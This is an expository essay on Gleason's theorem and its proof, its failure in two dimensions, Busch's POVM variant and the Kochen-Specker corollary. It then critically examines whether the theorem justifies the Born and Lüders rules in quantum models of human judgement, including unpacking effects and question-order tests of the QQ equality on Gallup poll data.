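and f(r) cannot exceed f(q). A finite number of moves of this kind leads from any point to any point further south, so the probability never rises on the way from the pole to the equator. It must then be constant along each latitude, with at most countably many exceptions, because each exception produces a jump and the jumps cannot add up to more than 1.

Let a be the squared cosine of a point's angle from the pole, and write the probability as h(a). By Pythagoras' theorem the three values of a in any frame sum to 1, and any three non-negative numbers with that sum occur in some frame. Hence

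h(a) + h(b) + h(c) = 1 whenever a + b + c = 1.

Since h(0) = 0, a frame with the values 1/2, 1/2 and 0 gives h(1/2) = 1/2, and one with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 then gives h(1/4) = 1/4. In general, comparing the frames (a, b, c) and (a + b, 0, c) gives h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b). So h(a) = a for every fraction and, because h never decreases, for the numbers in between. The exceptional latitudes need extra care but obey the same rule. A line at angle θ from the pole therefore has probability cos²θ, which is the Born rule for a state at the pole.

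In the plane, the corresponding condition is only h(a) + h(1 − a) = 1. It determines h(1/2), but h can be chosen freely on one side of that point.

The restriction to values between 0 and 1 also matters. Some discontinuous functions h satisfy h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b) even though h(a) is not a constant multiple of a, and they produce frame functions with no upper or lower bound. *Generalized Complex Spherical Harmonics, Frame Functions, and Gleason Theorem* (2012) cites a proof that infinitely many unbounded frame functions exist in every finite dimension of 3 or more.

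### The proof for all measures

Most measures assign probability 1 to no line, so Gleason needed a more general argument. He first showed that continuous frame functions on three-dimensional real space are regular. A continuous function on the sphere breaks down into spherical harmonics. The harmonics of degree 0 are constants, those of degree 1 are linear expressions in the coordinates x, y and z, and those of degree 2 come from quadratic expressions such as xy and x² − y². Rotating the sphere turns a harmonic into another of the same degree, and linear combinations of the rotated copies of any one harmonic give all the others of that degree. Rotated frame functions and their linear combinations are also frame functions, so either all the harmonics of a given degree are frame functions or none are, and testing one per degree is enough.

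Caves, Fuchs and colleagues (2003), in *Gleason-Type Derivations of the Quantum Probability Rule for Generalized Measurements*, test the harmonic (x + iy)ⁿ, where n is the degree and i the square root of −1. On the frame (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.71, −0.71) and (0, 0.71, 0.71) its values add up to

1 + 2(i/√2)ⁿ.

Harmonics of degree 1 or more average zero over the sphere, so they can be frame functions only if this total is zero. The total is 1 − 1 = 0 for n = 2 and nonzero for n = 1. For n = 3 and above, the second term is smaller than 1 in size, so it cannot cancel the first. Only degrees 0 and 2 remain. Their sum is a quadratic expression in x, y and z, which is what regularity means here. Landsman's version of the proof adds a technical step, missing from Gleason's paper, that excludes frame functions built from infinitely many harmonics.

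The hardest part is to show that every bounded frame function on this space is continuous. In outline, Landsman first subtracts a constant from such a function f so that its greatest lower bound is 0. For any small number ε, there is then a point where f is below ε/2, and we can turn the sphere so that this point is the north pole p. Landsman then defines g(x) as the sum of f(x) and the value of f at the point reached by turning x through 90° about the polar axis. This g is also a frame function, and g(p) is below ε. If x is on the equator, x and its turned copy form a frame with p, so g has the same value k everywhere on the equator.

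The great-circle argument from the special case now works approximately. Let q again be the northernmost point of a great circle, with r and s perpendicular points on it. The circle crosses the equator at a point perpendicular to q, so g(r) + g(s) = g(q) + k. The point s is also perpendicular to some point on the equator, so g(s) + k can be no more than the weight of g, which is 2k + g(p). Putting these together gives

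g(r) ≥ g(q) − g(p).

On the way south from q, then, g may rise but can fall by less than ε.

Next, choose a point z where g is within ε of its greatest lower bound in the northern hemisphere. Two descents of this kind lead to z from every point in some open patch of the sphere, so g is less than 3ε above its lower bound throughout that patch. Further great circles connect the patch with a neighbourhood of any other point, where g varies by at most four times as much. Near the pole, g therefore varies by less than 12ε. Since g(p) is below ε, g stays below 13ε there, and so does f, which lies between 0 and g. Applying the same great-circle argument to f shows that it varies by less than 52ε near every point. Since ε can be as small as we like, f is continuous.

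What remains is to reach higher dimensions and complex spaces. For a real space, extend f to vectors v of any length by setting F(v) equal to the squared length of v times the value of f in the direction of v. Any two vectors v and w lie in a three-dimensional subspace, where f is already known to be regular. Hence

F(v + w) + F(v − w) = 2F(v) + 2F(w)

for every pair, and a lemma that Jordan and von Neumann published in 1935 shows that F then comes from a single operator on the whole space. Complex spaces contain real subspaces in which all inner products are real numbers. The proof applies the real result to these and then joins them together, starting from a vector at which f is largest.

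### Two dimensions

Before Gleason found his proof, Richard Kadison, then a graduate student, had shown that the Born rule is not the only possible measure in dimension 2. A simple example in the real plane is

f(θ) = cos²(3θ),

where θ is the angle of a line. The perpendicular line has the value cos²(3θ + 270°) = sin²(3θ), so the two always add up to 1. The line at 0° has probability 1, and the only density operator that gives it this probability is the pure state at 0°. The table compares f with the Born rule for that state.

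| Angle of the line | cos²(3θ) | Born rule, cos²θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 15° | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 30° | 0 | 0.75 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.25 |
| 75° | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

The measure assigns probability 1 to the lines at both 0° and 60°, which no density operator can do for two different lines in the plane. It is smooth, so requiring continuity would not exclude it. Karmstrand and colleagues give an infinite family of such functions, based on cos 2θ, cos 6θ, cos 10θ and so on, of which only cos 2θ is regular. Many more irregular measures exist because, according to nLab's *Gleason's theorem*, one can choose any values from 0 to 1 for the angles from 0° up to 90°, then give each perpendicular line 1 minus that value.

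Complex two-dimensional space has the same problem. Its lines correspond to the points of an ordinary sphere, which physicists call the Bloch sphere, and orthogonal lines correspond to opposite points. For any direction λ, we can assign probability 1 to all points in the hemisphere centred on λ and 0 to all points in the other hemisphere. On the boundary, we assign 1 to one point of each opposite pair and 0 to the other. The probabilities of every orthogonal pair then add up to 1. But a point 60° from λ has probability 1, whereas the Born rule for a state at λ gives (1 + cos 60°)/2 = 0.75.

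This construction also provides a classical model of the Born rule in dimension 2. Suppose λ is drawn at random from the hemisphere around the state, with a density proportional to the cosine of its angle from the state. Each value of λ determines every answer in advance, yet the average over λ gives exactly the Born probabilities.

### Gleason's theorem for POVMs

A similar theorem does cover dimension 2, but it needs a larger class of measurements. An effect is a positive operator whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. Projections are effects, and so is 0.9P + 0.1(I − P), which could represent a "yes" on a record that is wrong one time in ten. A POVM is a list of effects that sum to the identity I. In 2003 the physicist Paul Busch considered functions that give every effect E a number from 0 to 1, with the numbers adding up to 1 over every POVM. He proved that all such functions have the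 form Tr(ρE) in any dimension. *A Gleason-type theorem for any dimension based on a gambling formulation* (2016) credits the result to Alexander Holevo's work from 1973.

The proof is much shorter than Gleason's. Caves and colleagues compare the POVM {E₁, E₂, E₃} with {E₁ + E₂, E₃}. The values of f must add up to 1 for each POVM, so f(E₁ + E₂) = f(E₁) + f(E₂). Dividing an effect into equal parts then shows that f(tE) = t·f(E) for every fraction t from 0 to 1, and since f never decreases as effects get larger, the same holds for every real t in that range. So f is linear, and any linear function of operators has the form Tr(ρE) for some ρ.

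An example shows how the extra premise excludes cos²(3θ). Suppose someone picks one of the lines at 0°, 60° and 120° at random and asks only the question that belongs to it. The effect for "yes" is the average of the three projections, which is I/2. A fair coin landing heads has the same effect, so under Busch's premise "yes" must have a probability of 0.5. Under cos²(3θ), however, "yes" is certain for all three lines, so its probability would be 1. *A Gleason-type theorem for qubits based on mixtures of projective measurements* (2018) proves that random choices between projective measurements are enough to derive the Born rule in dimension 2.

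Sources disagree about the strength of Busch's theorem. *Quantum realism and quantum surrealism* (2012) calls it "a much stronger version of Gleason's", whereas Landsman calls it logically weaker, though more useful in physics. The disagreement is partly verbal, because the theorem covers more cases but assumes more to do so. There is also a real dispute over whether noncontextuality is a reasonable assumption for effects. Caves and colleagues accept that they assume it rather than derive it. They argue that the formalism already uses the same operator for an outcome that two measurements share, so giving that outcome two different probabilities would ignore part of the formalism. They also argue that if a theory starts from measurements and their outcomes, nothing makes projective measurements fundamental. Critics answer that POVMs are not fundamental, and that one should assume noncontextuality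 only for the projective measurements that underlie them.

The coin example supports the critics, at least in dimension 2. The premise requires a randomly chosen question and a coin toss to have equal probabilities simply because the same operator represents both. Someone who doubts the Born rule in dimension 2 has no independent reason to accept that, so the theorem is unlikely to persuade them.

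### The Kochen-Specker theorem

A corollary of Gleason's theorem is that in dimension 3 or more, no generalised probability measure gives every projection either 0 or 1. If one did, some line in each frame would have probability 1, and ρ would have to be the pure state on that line. The Born rule would then give a probability of 0.5 to any line at 45° to it. The corollary is false in dimension 2, since the hemisphere construction uses only 0 and 1.

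A measure of this kind would assign a definite answer to every question, with exactly one "yes" in each frame. The corollary shows that this is impossible if the answer to a question must stay the same whatever alternatives accompany it, but it does not exclude answers that depend on the alternatives.

The corollary concerns infinitely many lines, but in 1967 Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved a finite form of it. In any space of dimension 3 or more, there is a finite set of lines that cannot each be labelled 0 or 1 so that every frame in the set has exactly one line labelled 1. Kochen and Specker constructed such a set explicitly, but Hrushovski and Pitowsky point out that its existence follows from Gleason's theorem by logic alone. The assumption that a measure takes only the values 0 and 1 leads to a contradiction. Any proof of that contradiction has finitely many steps, so it can involve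 only finitely many frames, and the lines in those frames form the required set.

Hrushovski and Pitowsky use similar reasoning to prove results about probabilities other than 0 and 1 on finite sets of lines. Any two oblique lines belong to some finite set on which, if either line has probability 1, the other must have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. They also show that for any two lines x and z at an angle θ, and any margin of error, there is a finite set containing both lines on which, if z has probability 1, the probability of x must be within that margin of the Born rule's value, cos²θ. Hrushovski and Pitowsky do not expect a finite set to force the exact value in general.

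## What Gleason's theorem supports in a theory of judgement

Psychologists who use quantum probability often cite Gleason's theorem as a reason for adopting the Born rule. In *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, Pothos and Busemeyer write that the theorem shows that the quantum way of assigning probabilities to subspaces is unique. In *Quantum principles in psychology* (2013), their reply to commentators, they write that it establishes that probabilities must come from the squared lengths of projections. Uniqueness matters to them because they think explanations built from separate heuristics risk being arbitrary. A theorist can adjust each heuristic independently, whereas the axioms of a probability theory constrain one another. If Gleason's theorem applies to judgement, a modeller doesn't have to choose the probability rule.

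Written out in full, the inference from the theorem to psychology has four premises:

1. The possible answers to a question are projections on a Hilbert space of dimension 3 or more.
2. Every frame in that space is a question the person could answer.
3. The probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive answers add up to 1.
4. The probability of an answer does not depend on the alternatives listed with it (noncontextuality).

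If all four are true, a single density operator gives the person's probability for every answer through the Born rule.

The inference is valid, but short statements of it are often loose. Pothos and Busemeyer mention only that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. They leave out the condition on dimension, and noncontextuality is only implicit in the idea of assigning a number to each subspace. Aerts and colleagues, in their theory of economic decisions without known odds, cite the theorem for spaces of dimension "greater than 3" and conclude that every generalised probability measure comes from some unit vector. But dimension 3 is enough, and some measures need a density operator. The measure that gives every line in three-dimensional space a probability of 1/3 satisfies all the premises, but no unit vector produces it, because a unit vector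 always gives its own line a probability of 1. So even if the theorem applies to a person, it is a further assumption that the person's state of belief is a single vector.

### Hilbert space as an assumption

Most quantum models of judgement assume that answers are projections. Busemeyer and colleagues postulate that events are subspaces and, separately, that the judged probability of an event is the squared length of the state's projection onto it (the Born rule). Their predictions follow from these postulates and do not depend on Gleason's theorem. Doubts about the theorem's relevance therefore do not count against the predictions, but they do mean that the Born rule, like any other postulate, has to be justified by how well it fits data.

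The one attempt to do better is *The (virtual) conceptual necessity of quantum probabilities in cognitive psychology* (Blutner and beim Graben, 2013), which treats a cognitive test as a function from the state before the test to the state after it. Blutner and beim Graben argue that, under very general conditions, the properties such tests can detect form an orthomodular lattice, and that Gleason's theorem then makes quantum probabilities a conceptual necessity. The last step needs more than orthomodularity, because every Boolean algebra is also an orthomodular lattice, and its probabilities are entirely classical. Gleason's theorem requires a lattice of subspaces, and getting one from an orthomodular lattice takes further conditions, such as Piron's, for which nobody has given a psychological reason.

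Gleason's theorem requires at least three dimensions, but Pothos and Busemeyer introduce their rule with a two-dimensional example. They ask whether a person is happy, represent "happy" and "unhappy" by two perpendicular lines in a plane, and appeal to the theorem in the same paragraph. When they add a question about whether the person is employed, its lines lie in the same plane. The theorem does not hold there, because measures such as cos²(3θ) also satisfy its other premises.

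Pothos and Busemeyer make the same mistake with the Kochen-Specker theorem, which they cite for the claim that a person in a superposition of "happy" and "unhappy" is in neither condition until the question forces a decision. Like Gleason's theorem, it requires at least three dimensions. In two dimensions, as in this example, a classical model in which every answer exists in advance can reproduce the Born probabilities. The psychological claim may still be right, since people surely make up some answers on the spot, but the theorem doesn't support it here.

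Proponents can reply that the plane is only a simplification for teaching, and that real judgements need many more dimensions. In Busemeyer and colleagues' version of the Linda problem, the question about feminism calls to mind three features with two values each (feminist or not, young or old, gay or straight), which gives eight dimensions. The question about Linda's job uses another set of axes in the same space, for four professions and two salary levels. A person who could think about all five features together would need 64 dimensions. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that a realistic model might have 100.

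Adding dimensions does not automatically make the theorem apply. If we add a feature for age to the example about happiness, the space has four dimensions and "happy" becomes a plane containing the lines "happy and young" and "happy and old". Each answer about happiness or employment can still have probability cos²(3θ), split equally between "young" and "old". The probabilities then add up to 1 for any question about happiness or employment, with or without age. Gleason's theorem excludes this assignment only if the person also has probabilities for lines that mix the features, such as the one halfway between "happy and young" and "unhappy and old". It is hard to say what question that line would be an answer to.

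Busch's theorem for POVMs would cover the two-dimensional models, but it requires an extra premise about randomly chosen questions, which is at least as hard to defend for people as it is for particles.

### Questions that nobody asks

In a physics laboratory, an experimenter can turn a polarising filter to any angle, so it makes some sense to suppose that every frame corresponds to a possible measurement. But psychologists ask only a handful of questions in a study, and for nearly all the other frames in the space, nobody knows what the question would be.

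When people are asked only a few questions, the premises about probability exclude very little. In *Testing Ambiguity and Machina Preferences Within a Quantum-theoretic Framework for Decision-making*, Aerts, Geriente et al. (2017) asked 200 friends and colleagues to bet on an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that were yellow or black in an unknown proportion. Given a choice between winning $100 on red and winning it on black, 163 chose red. Given a choice between "red or yellow" and "yellow or black", 156 chose "yellow or black". No classical probabilities for the colours make both majority choices the better bet. The Born rule gives the two observed proportions, 0.815 and 0.78, if the state is at 0° and the lines for the two majority answers are at 25.5° and 28°. But some pair of angles would fit any two proportions, so this agreement by itself is no evidence for the rule.

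Fixing the angles in advance gives the Born rule some content, but that content does not come from additivity and noncontextuality. Suppose two yes-no questions have their "yes" lines at 0° and 45°. A person who is certain of "yes" to both satisfies both premises, since the probabilities for each question are 1 and 0. The Born rule forbids this, because certainty about one line gives the other a probability of 0.5. In three dimensions Gleason's theorem also forbids it, but only through further frames that connect the two lines. Hrushovski and Pitowsky's results show that finitely many frames are enough to exclude double certainty, but a psychologist would still have to find a meaningful question for each frame.

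An arrangement of five lines in three-dimensional space shows how much room is left. Each line is at right angles to the next, and the fifth is at right angles to the first. To construct them, take five unit vectors that are tilted 48° from the vertical, each 144° further round the vertical axis than the one before. The inner product of two neighbours is then

cos²48° + sin²48° × cos 144° = 0.45 − 0.45 = 0,

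to two decimal places. (The exact angle is slightly over 48°.) Every pair of neighbours belongs to one frame, whose third line is perpendicular to both. In psychological terms, there are five statements and five questions. Each question offers two neighbouring statements, which exclude each other, and a third answer, "neither".

If each person has a definite opinion on every statement, whichever question it appears in, at most two of the five can be true for that person, because neighbours exclude each other. The probabilities of the five statements are averages over people, so they add up to at most 2.

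Under the Born rule the total can be higher. A vertical state gives each statement a probability of 1/√5, or 0.447, so the total is √5, about 2.24. No state gives a higher total. The sum of the five projections multiplies vertical vectors by √5 and horizontal ones by about 1.38, so the total for any state is a weighted average of those two numbers.

Additivity and noncontextuality alone allow a still higher total. If each of the five statements has a probability of 0.5 and each "neither" has a probability of 0, the answers to every question add up to 1, every statement has the same probability in both questions where it appears, and the five statements total 2.5. The total cannot go higher, because the probabilities of two neighbours cannot add up to more than 1.

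Gleason's theorem implies that no measure on all the frames of the space extends these numbers, but an experimenter who asked only the five questions would notice nothing wrong with them. People could give answers that respected additivity and noncontextuality throughout and still broke the Born rule. The box with three chambers and three windows has a similar structure, but its total of 1.5 is impossible for lines in a Hilbert space because three mutually orthogonal lines share a frame. With five lines in a cycle, no frame contains more than two of them, so the constraints among the questions asked do not force the total down to 2.24.

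One can defend the assumption about frames as a requirement on models rather than a fact about people. A modeller may want one rule that covers any question somebody might add later, and the Born rule is the only candidate if the model has a Hilbert space and a single noncontextual measure. This seems a fair use of the theorem, and it gives a modeller good reason to try the Born rule first, but people's answers could still contradict that rule.

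### Unpacking effects

If every respondent must pick exactly one answer from a list, additivity is guaranteed, because the shares add up to 1 whatever the respondents believe. It is not guaranteed when people state probabilities as numbers, and noncontextuality is not guaranteed in either case.

Together the two premises have a consequence that experiments can check. Aerts, Beltran and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II*, illustrate it with a question about the winner of the next US presidential election, adapted from experiments that Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky published in 1997. One list of answers is "Democrat" and "non-Democrat". A longer list is "Democrat", "Republican" and "Independent". By additivity the probabilities in each list sum to 1, and by noncontextuality "Democrat" has the same probability in both. Subtracting it from each list gives

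P(non-Democrat) = P(Republican) + P(Independent).

People's judgements often violate this equation, and psychologists call these violations unpacking effects. The unpacking is explicit when people judge the sub-cases separately, as in the longer list. It is implicit when they judge one answer that mentions the sub-cases, such as "an Independent or a Republican rather than a Democrat". According to Aerts and colleagues, the explicit effects are generally stronger.

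Naming specific cases in an event's description can raise or lower its judged probability. Busemeyer and colleagues cite Rottenstreich and Tversky's finding that people judge death by murder more likely when the description divides it into murder by a stranger and murder by an acquaintance. In a 2004 study by Steven Sloman and colleagues, people judged death from disease less likely when the description read "pneumonia or other diseases". A simple tendency to judge an event more likely whenever more details come to mind would explain the murder result but not the disease result.

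Which premise fails depends on how the researchers collect the judgements. If people choose from lists, the probabilities in each list sum to 1 automatically, so any discrepancy must come from a change in the probability of "Democrat", which violates noncontextuality. If separate groups each judge the probability of a different description, the probabilities may fail to add up even though no description has appeared with different alternatives. Rottenstreich and Tversky used four groups, each with a single description. Aerts and colleagues acknowledge that applying such data to their own argument would require repeating the experiment with separate lists. The evidence therefore counts against additivity and noncontextuality jointly, and it is less clear how strongly it counts against noncontextuality itself.

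Aerts and colleagues show that if "Democrat" is the same projection in both questions, then "non-Democrat" and "an Independent or a Republican" must also be the same projection, because each question has only two answers and a projection has exactly one complement. A defender therefore cannot explain a difference between their probabilities by treating only these two phrases as different projections. The defender would have to say that "Democrat" also changes its meaning with the wording of the alternative. With that assumption, the modeller could fit any unpacking effect, and the theorem would no longer connect the two judgements.

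Noncontextuality is an odd premise for this field, where researchers usually present sensitivity to context as a strength of their models. Pothos and Busemeyer hold that people construct a judgement from the question and the current context. This is consistent with noncontextuality if context affects judgement only through the state. A story or an earlier answer would then change a person's state of belief, and that state would fix the probability of each answer, whatever other answers are listed with it. But if reading the list also changes the state, each list has its own measure. Gleason's theorem then does not apply, because no single measure covers all the frames. Unpacking effects suggest that the list does sometimes change the state.

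### The Lüders rule

Busemeyer and colleagues have another reply to the unpacking results. They propose that a person who reads an unpacked description considers the sub-cases one after another, so the judgement is the probability of a sequence of answers rather than of a single projection. This account needs a rule for how an earlier answer changes the state of belief. Like most quantum models of judgement, theirs uses the Lüders rule, which projects the state onto the answer's subspace and rescales it to length 1.

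For example, let three perpendicular axes stand for "Independent", "Republican" and "Democrat", with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Taking the square roots of these probabilities gives a state vector, (0.45, 0.55, 0.71). Suppose the person then learns that the winner is not a Democrat. Projecting the vector onto the plane of the other two axes gives (0.45, 0.55, 0), with squared length 0.5. Dividing by the length gives (0.63, 0.77, 0), so the new probabilities are 0.4 for "Independent" and 0.6 for "Republican". Ordinary conditional probability gives the same result, since 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

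After the answer P, the density operator ρ becomes PρP/Tr(ρP). The probability of answering P and then Q is the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q in this new state. For a pure state ψ, this is the squared length of QPψ.

When P and Q do not commute, the rule can produce unpacking effects. Let the state be at 0° in a plane, a sub-case at 30° and the event at 60°. Judged directly, the event has probability cos²60° = 0.25. A person who first considers the sub-case accepts it with probability 0.75, which moves the state to 30°, and then accepts the event with probability 0.75. This route contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The route through the sub-case's complement, at 120°, contributes 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The total is 0.625, so the event seems more likely when unpacked. If we exchange the two lines, so that the event is at 30° and the sub-case at 60°, the direct judgement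 is 0.75 and each route contributes 0.1875, so unpacking lowers the probability to 0.375.

Interference is the difference between the direct probability and the sum over the two routes. It can have either sign, so one mechanism covers both the murder result and the pneumonia result. Support theory, the account of unpacking that Tversky developed with Derek Koehler, explains only cases like murder. But interference predicts the direction of an effect only if something else fixes its sign. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that an unlikely sub-case sends memory along a poor route to the conclusion. This is plausible, but they do not measure the angles independently of the judgements.

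Aerts and colleagues raise two objections. First, the account assumes that all participants consider the sub-cases before the main event, although nothing in the experiment makes them do so. Second, it conflicts with the natural relation between the questions. A Republican winner and an Independent winner exclude each other, and each is a non-Democrat, so their lines should be perpendicular and lie inside the "non-Democrat" plane. Projections related in this way commute and therefore produce no interference. Aerts and colleagues conclude that how people choose among answers depends on the alternatives in front of them, and they replace the Born rule with a more general one.

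The second objection seems more serious for explicit lists, where people see the sub-cases as rival answers to one question. The sequential account is more believable for a description like "pneumonia or other diseases", which may lead someone to think of pneumonia first. Even where the sequential account succeeds, it does not restore the argument from Gleason's theorem, because it treats an unpacked judgement as the probability of a sequence, and the theorem is about measures on projections. The account relies on the Lüders rule instead.

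### Does Gleason's theorem also force the Lüders rule?

Gianni Cassinelli and Nino Zanghì proved in 1983 that, in a precise sense, it does. Suppose that a generalised probability measure μ describes a state on a space of dimension 3 or more, and that an event P with μ(P) above 0 turns out to be true. We look for a new measure ν that agrees with ordinary conditioning on every event inside P:

ν(Q) = μ(Q)/μ(P) whenever Q ≤ P.

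In the election example, this condition covers "Independent", "Republican" and every oblique line in their plane. It does not directly cover a line outside that plane, such as the one halfway between "Republican" and "Democrat". Cassinelli and Zanghì showed that exactly one measure on the whole lattice nevertheless satisfies the condition, the one given by the Lüders rule, so the probability for the halfway line must be 0.3.

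The proof uses Gleason's theorem to represent ν by a density operator σ. Setting Q = P in the condition gives ν(P) = 1, so σ assigns probability 0 to everything orthogonal to P. Because σ is positive, this implies σ = PσP. The condition also fixes the probability of every line inside P, and these probabilities determine σ there, just as the probabilities of a few lines determine a density operator in general. Hence σ = PρP/Tr(ρP).

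The uniqueness fails in two dimensions, where Gleason's theorem does not apply. Suppose that the answer "yes" is the line at 0° in the plane. The only events inside it are the line itself and the impossible event, so the condition requires only that "yes" be certain. The Born rule for a state at 0°, which gives a line at angle θ the probability cos²θ, meets this condition, and so does the measure cos²(3θ). After "yes", a line at 30° has a probability of 0.75 under the Born rule and 0 under the other measure. Conditioning inside the observed event therefore does not determine how likely any answer to an incompatible question should be in the two-dimensional models that illustrate most papers on quantum cognition.

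In larger spaces, the result is a good reason to prefer the Lüders rule to other mathematical rules for changing a state, but it does not show that people change their beliefs this way. The result assumes that a person's probabilities satisfy all the premises of Gleason's theorem before and after the answer, that the person is certain of the answer after giving it, and that the person correctly conditions the probabilities of all events contained in the answer. These are psychological assumptions, and betting arguments for coherence could at most show that people ought to satisfy them.

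Some data count against the claim about conditioning. Busemeyer and colleagues report a 1988 study by John Miyamoto and colleagues in which 150 people judged events in a story about rain and temperature in Seattle. On average, they gave the likelier event a probability of 0.71 and both events together 0.61. Correct conditioning would then give the less likely event a probability of 0.61/0.71 = 0.86 given the likelier one, and the Lüders rule would require the same ratio if people consider the likelier event first. People's average judgement of this conditional probability was 0.47. This was the most extreme result among four stories, and Busemeyer and colleagues point out that people may have ignored the condition, since they gave the less likely event 0.49 without it, but even then we could not assume that people condition correctly.

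More favourable evidence comes from a mock-trial experiment by Jennifer Trueblood and Busemeyer, in which 291 students judged the probability of guilt before any evidence and again after hearing each side. The final average was 0.54 when a strong prosecution came before a strong defence, and 0.69 in the opposite order. A quantum model that applies the Lüders rule to incompatible perspectives, one for each side, gave 0.53 and 0.70. A model in which people average each new piece of evidence into their current estimate gave 0.44 and 0.76. The quantum model's fit is impressive, but Trueblood and Busemeyer fitted the rotation between perspectives to the same judgements, so the result supports the rotation and the Lüders rule only in combination.

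## Question order and the equality that projections predict

Pairs of yes-no questions test the quantum rules more cleanly than the mock-trial judgements did. If people's answers follow the Born rule and the Lüders rule, the answers in one order must be related exactly to the answers in the other. This relation contains no angle, dimension or other quantity that a modeller could adjust.

### Projecting in two orders

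Tull and Ozawa work through a textbook example by Busemeyer and Bruza. Two perpendicular lines in a plane represent "yes" and "no" to question B, and the state ψ has coordinates (0.84, 0.55) along these lines. A person who answers B first therefore says "yes" with probability 0.70 and "no" with probability 0.30. The "yes" line for question A is at 45° to each of B's lines and about 12° from the state.

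Let P be the projection onto "yes" to A and Q the projection onto "no" to B. If A comes first, the probability of this pair of answers is the squared length of QPψ. Projecting the state onto the nearby A line leaves a squared length of 0.96, and projecting the result onto the B line, 45° away, halves it to 0.48. If B comes first, the probability is the squared length of PQψ. The first projection now leaves 0.30, and the second halves that to 0.15. The same two answers are more than three times as likely when A comes first. The angle between the two lines is the same in either order, so the difference comes entirely from the angle between the state and the first line.

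*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) uses the same numbers for a question about Al Gore (A) and one about Bill Clinton (B). The probability of a "yes" is 0.96 for Gore when his question comes first and 0.70 for Clinton when his does, a gap of 26 points. The gap disappears when each question comes second, because either answer to the first question leaves the state at 45° to both possible answers to the second, which makes the probability of a "yes" 0.50 for both men.

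If the projections P and Q commute, there is no order effect. Tull and Ozawa prove the converse, that P and Q commute if no state gives an order effect. Take a state ψ in P's subspace. Then QPψ is just Qψ, and without an order effect PQψ must have the same length. Qψ therefore loses no length when projected onto P, so it lies in P's subspace. Q thus maps P's subspace into itself, and a symmetric operator that does this commutes with P. If the model is right, an order effect is evidence that the questions are incompatible. The absence of an effect in one sample does not prove that they are compatible, because incompatible questions may show no order effect in that particular state.

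Wang and Busemeyer expect two questions to be incompatible mainly when people have rarely considered them together and have to construct their answers on the spot. With enough experience considering them together, a person could form one set of axes for both.

### The Clinton-Gore poll

Gallup asked the two questions on 6 and 7 September 1997. Wang and Busemeyer analyse the responses of people who answered yes or no to both, of whom 447 were asked about Clinton first and 432 about Gore first.

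| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| Clinton no, Gore yes | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No to both | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |

The share of "yes" answers about Clinton was 53% when his question came first and 59% when it followed Gore's. Gore's share was 76% when his question came first and 67% when it followed Clinton's. The gap between them shrank from 23 points when each was asked about first to 8 points when each was asked about second, which the pollster David Moore called a consistency effect.

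If the answers had the same joint distribution in both orders, the columns would match, but the top row rises by 7.3 points when Gore comes first and the bottom row falls by 7.6. These changes almost cancel, so the share of people who gave different answers about the two men is nearly the same in both orders, at 0.221 when Gore comes second and 0.225 when he comes first.

### Deriving the QQ equality

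Projections predict this near-coincidence. Let P now be "yes" to A and Q "yes" to B, and let ρ be the state. After "yes" to A the unscaled state is PρP, so the probability of "yes" to A and then "yes" to B is

Tr(QPρPQ) = Tr(PQPρ).

The two sides are equal because moving an operator from one end of a product to the other does not change the trace, and Q² = Q. For "no" and then "no", replace P by I − P and Q by I − Q. The operator in the middle becomes

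(I − P)(I − Q)(I − P)
= (I − P) − (I − P)Q(I − P)
= I − P − Q + PQ + QP − PQP.

Adding the PQP from the two "yes" answers removes the last term. The probability of matching answers when A comes first is therefore

Tr((I + PQ + QP − P − Q)ρ).

Exchanging P and Q leaves this expression unchanged, so the probability of matching answers is the same when B comes first. The probability of different answers must then be the same as well:

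p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes).

Wang and Busemeyer call this the QQ equality, for "quantum question". Gerd Niestegge had derived it independently in 2008 in a study of the axioms of quantum theory.

The proof holds for any number of dimensions, any angle between the subspaces, and both pure and mixed states. People can also differ in their states and projections, because the equality holds for each person and therefore for the average, as long as question order is assigned at random. The proof does require the Lüders rule, and it assumes that only the first answer changes the state before the second question.

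In the textbook example, the probability of giving different answers to the two questions is 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50 when the Gore question comes first and 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 when the Clinton question comes first. In the poll, the corresponding totals differ by 0.003.

### The survey evidence

To test the equality, Wang and Busemeyer subtracted one total from the other and divided the difference by its standard error. A result beyond ±1.96 counts against the equality at the 5 per cent level. They applied this test to four Gallup polls that Moore had chosen to illustrate four kinds of order effect, and to two laboratory experiments of their own. In the table, A is the question listed first.

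| Questions (A, B) | Change in "yes" when asked second (A, B) | Different answers, A first | Different answers, B first | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton honest, Gore honest | +0.05, −0.09 | 0.221 | 0.225 | −0.11 |
| Gingrich honest, Dole honest | −0.07, +0.03 | 0.403 | 0.406 | −0.09 |
| Many whites dislike blacks, many blacks dislike whites | +0.12, +0.10 | 0.179 | 0.198 | −0.74 |
| Pete Rose, Joe Jackson eligible for the baseball Hall of Fame | −0.12, −0.13 | 0.342 | 0.190 | 5.30 |
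| The hostility questions again, in the laboratory | +0.23, +0.15 | 0.353 | 0.278 | 1.22 |
| Affirmative action for minorities, for women | +0.07, −0.05 | 0.203 | 0.160 | 0.83 |

Five of the six data sets are consistent with the equality. The baseball poll violates it badly, and Wang and Busemeyer argue that the equality should not hold there. Before each question, the interviewer explained why the player was barred from the Hall of Fame (Rose had gambled on baseball, and Jackson was accused of taking money to fix the 1919 World Series). Respondents therefore received new information between the two questions, which the proof does not allow. This explanation is sensible, but they gave it after Moore had published the poll's results.

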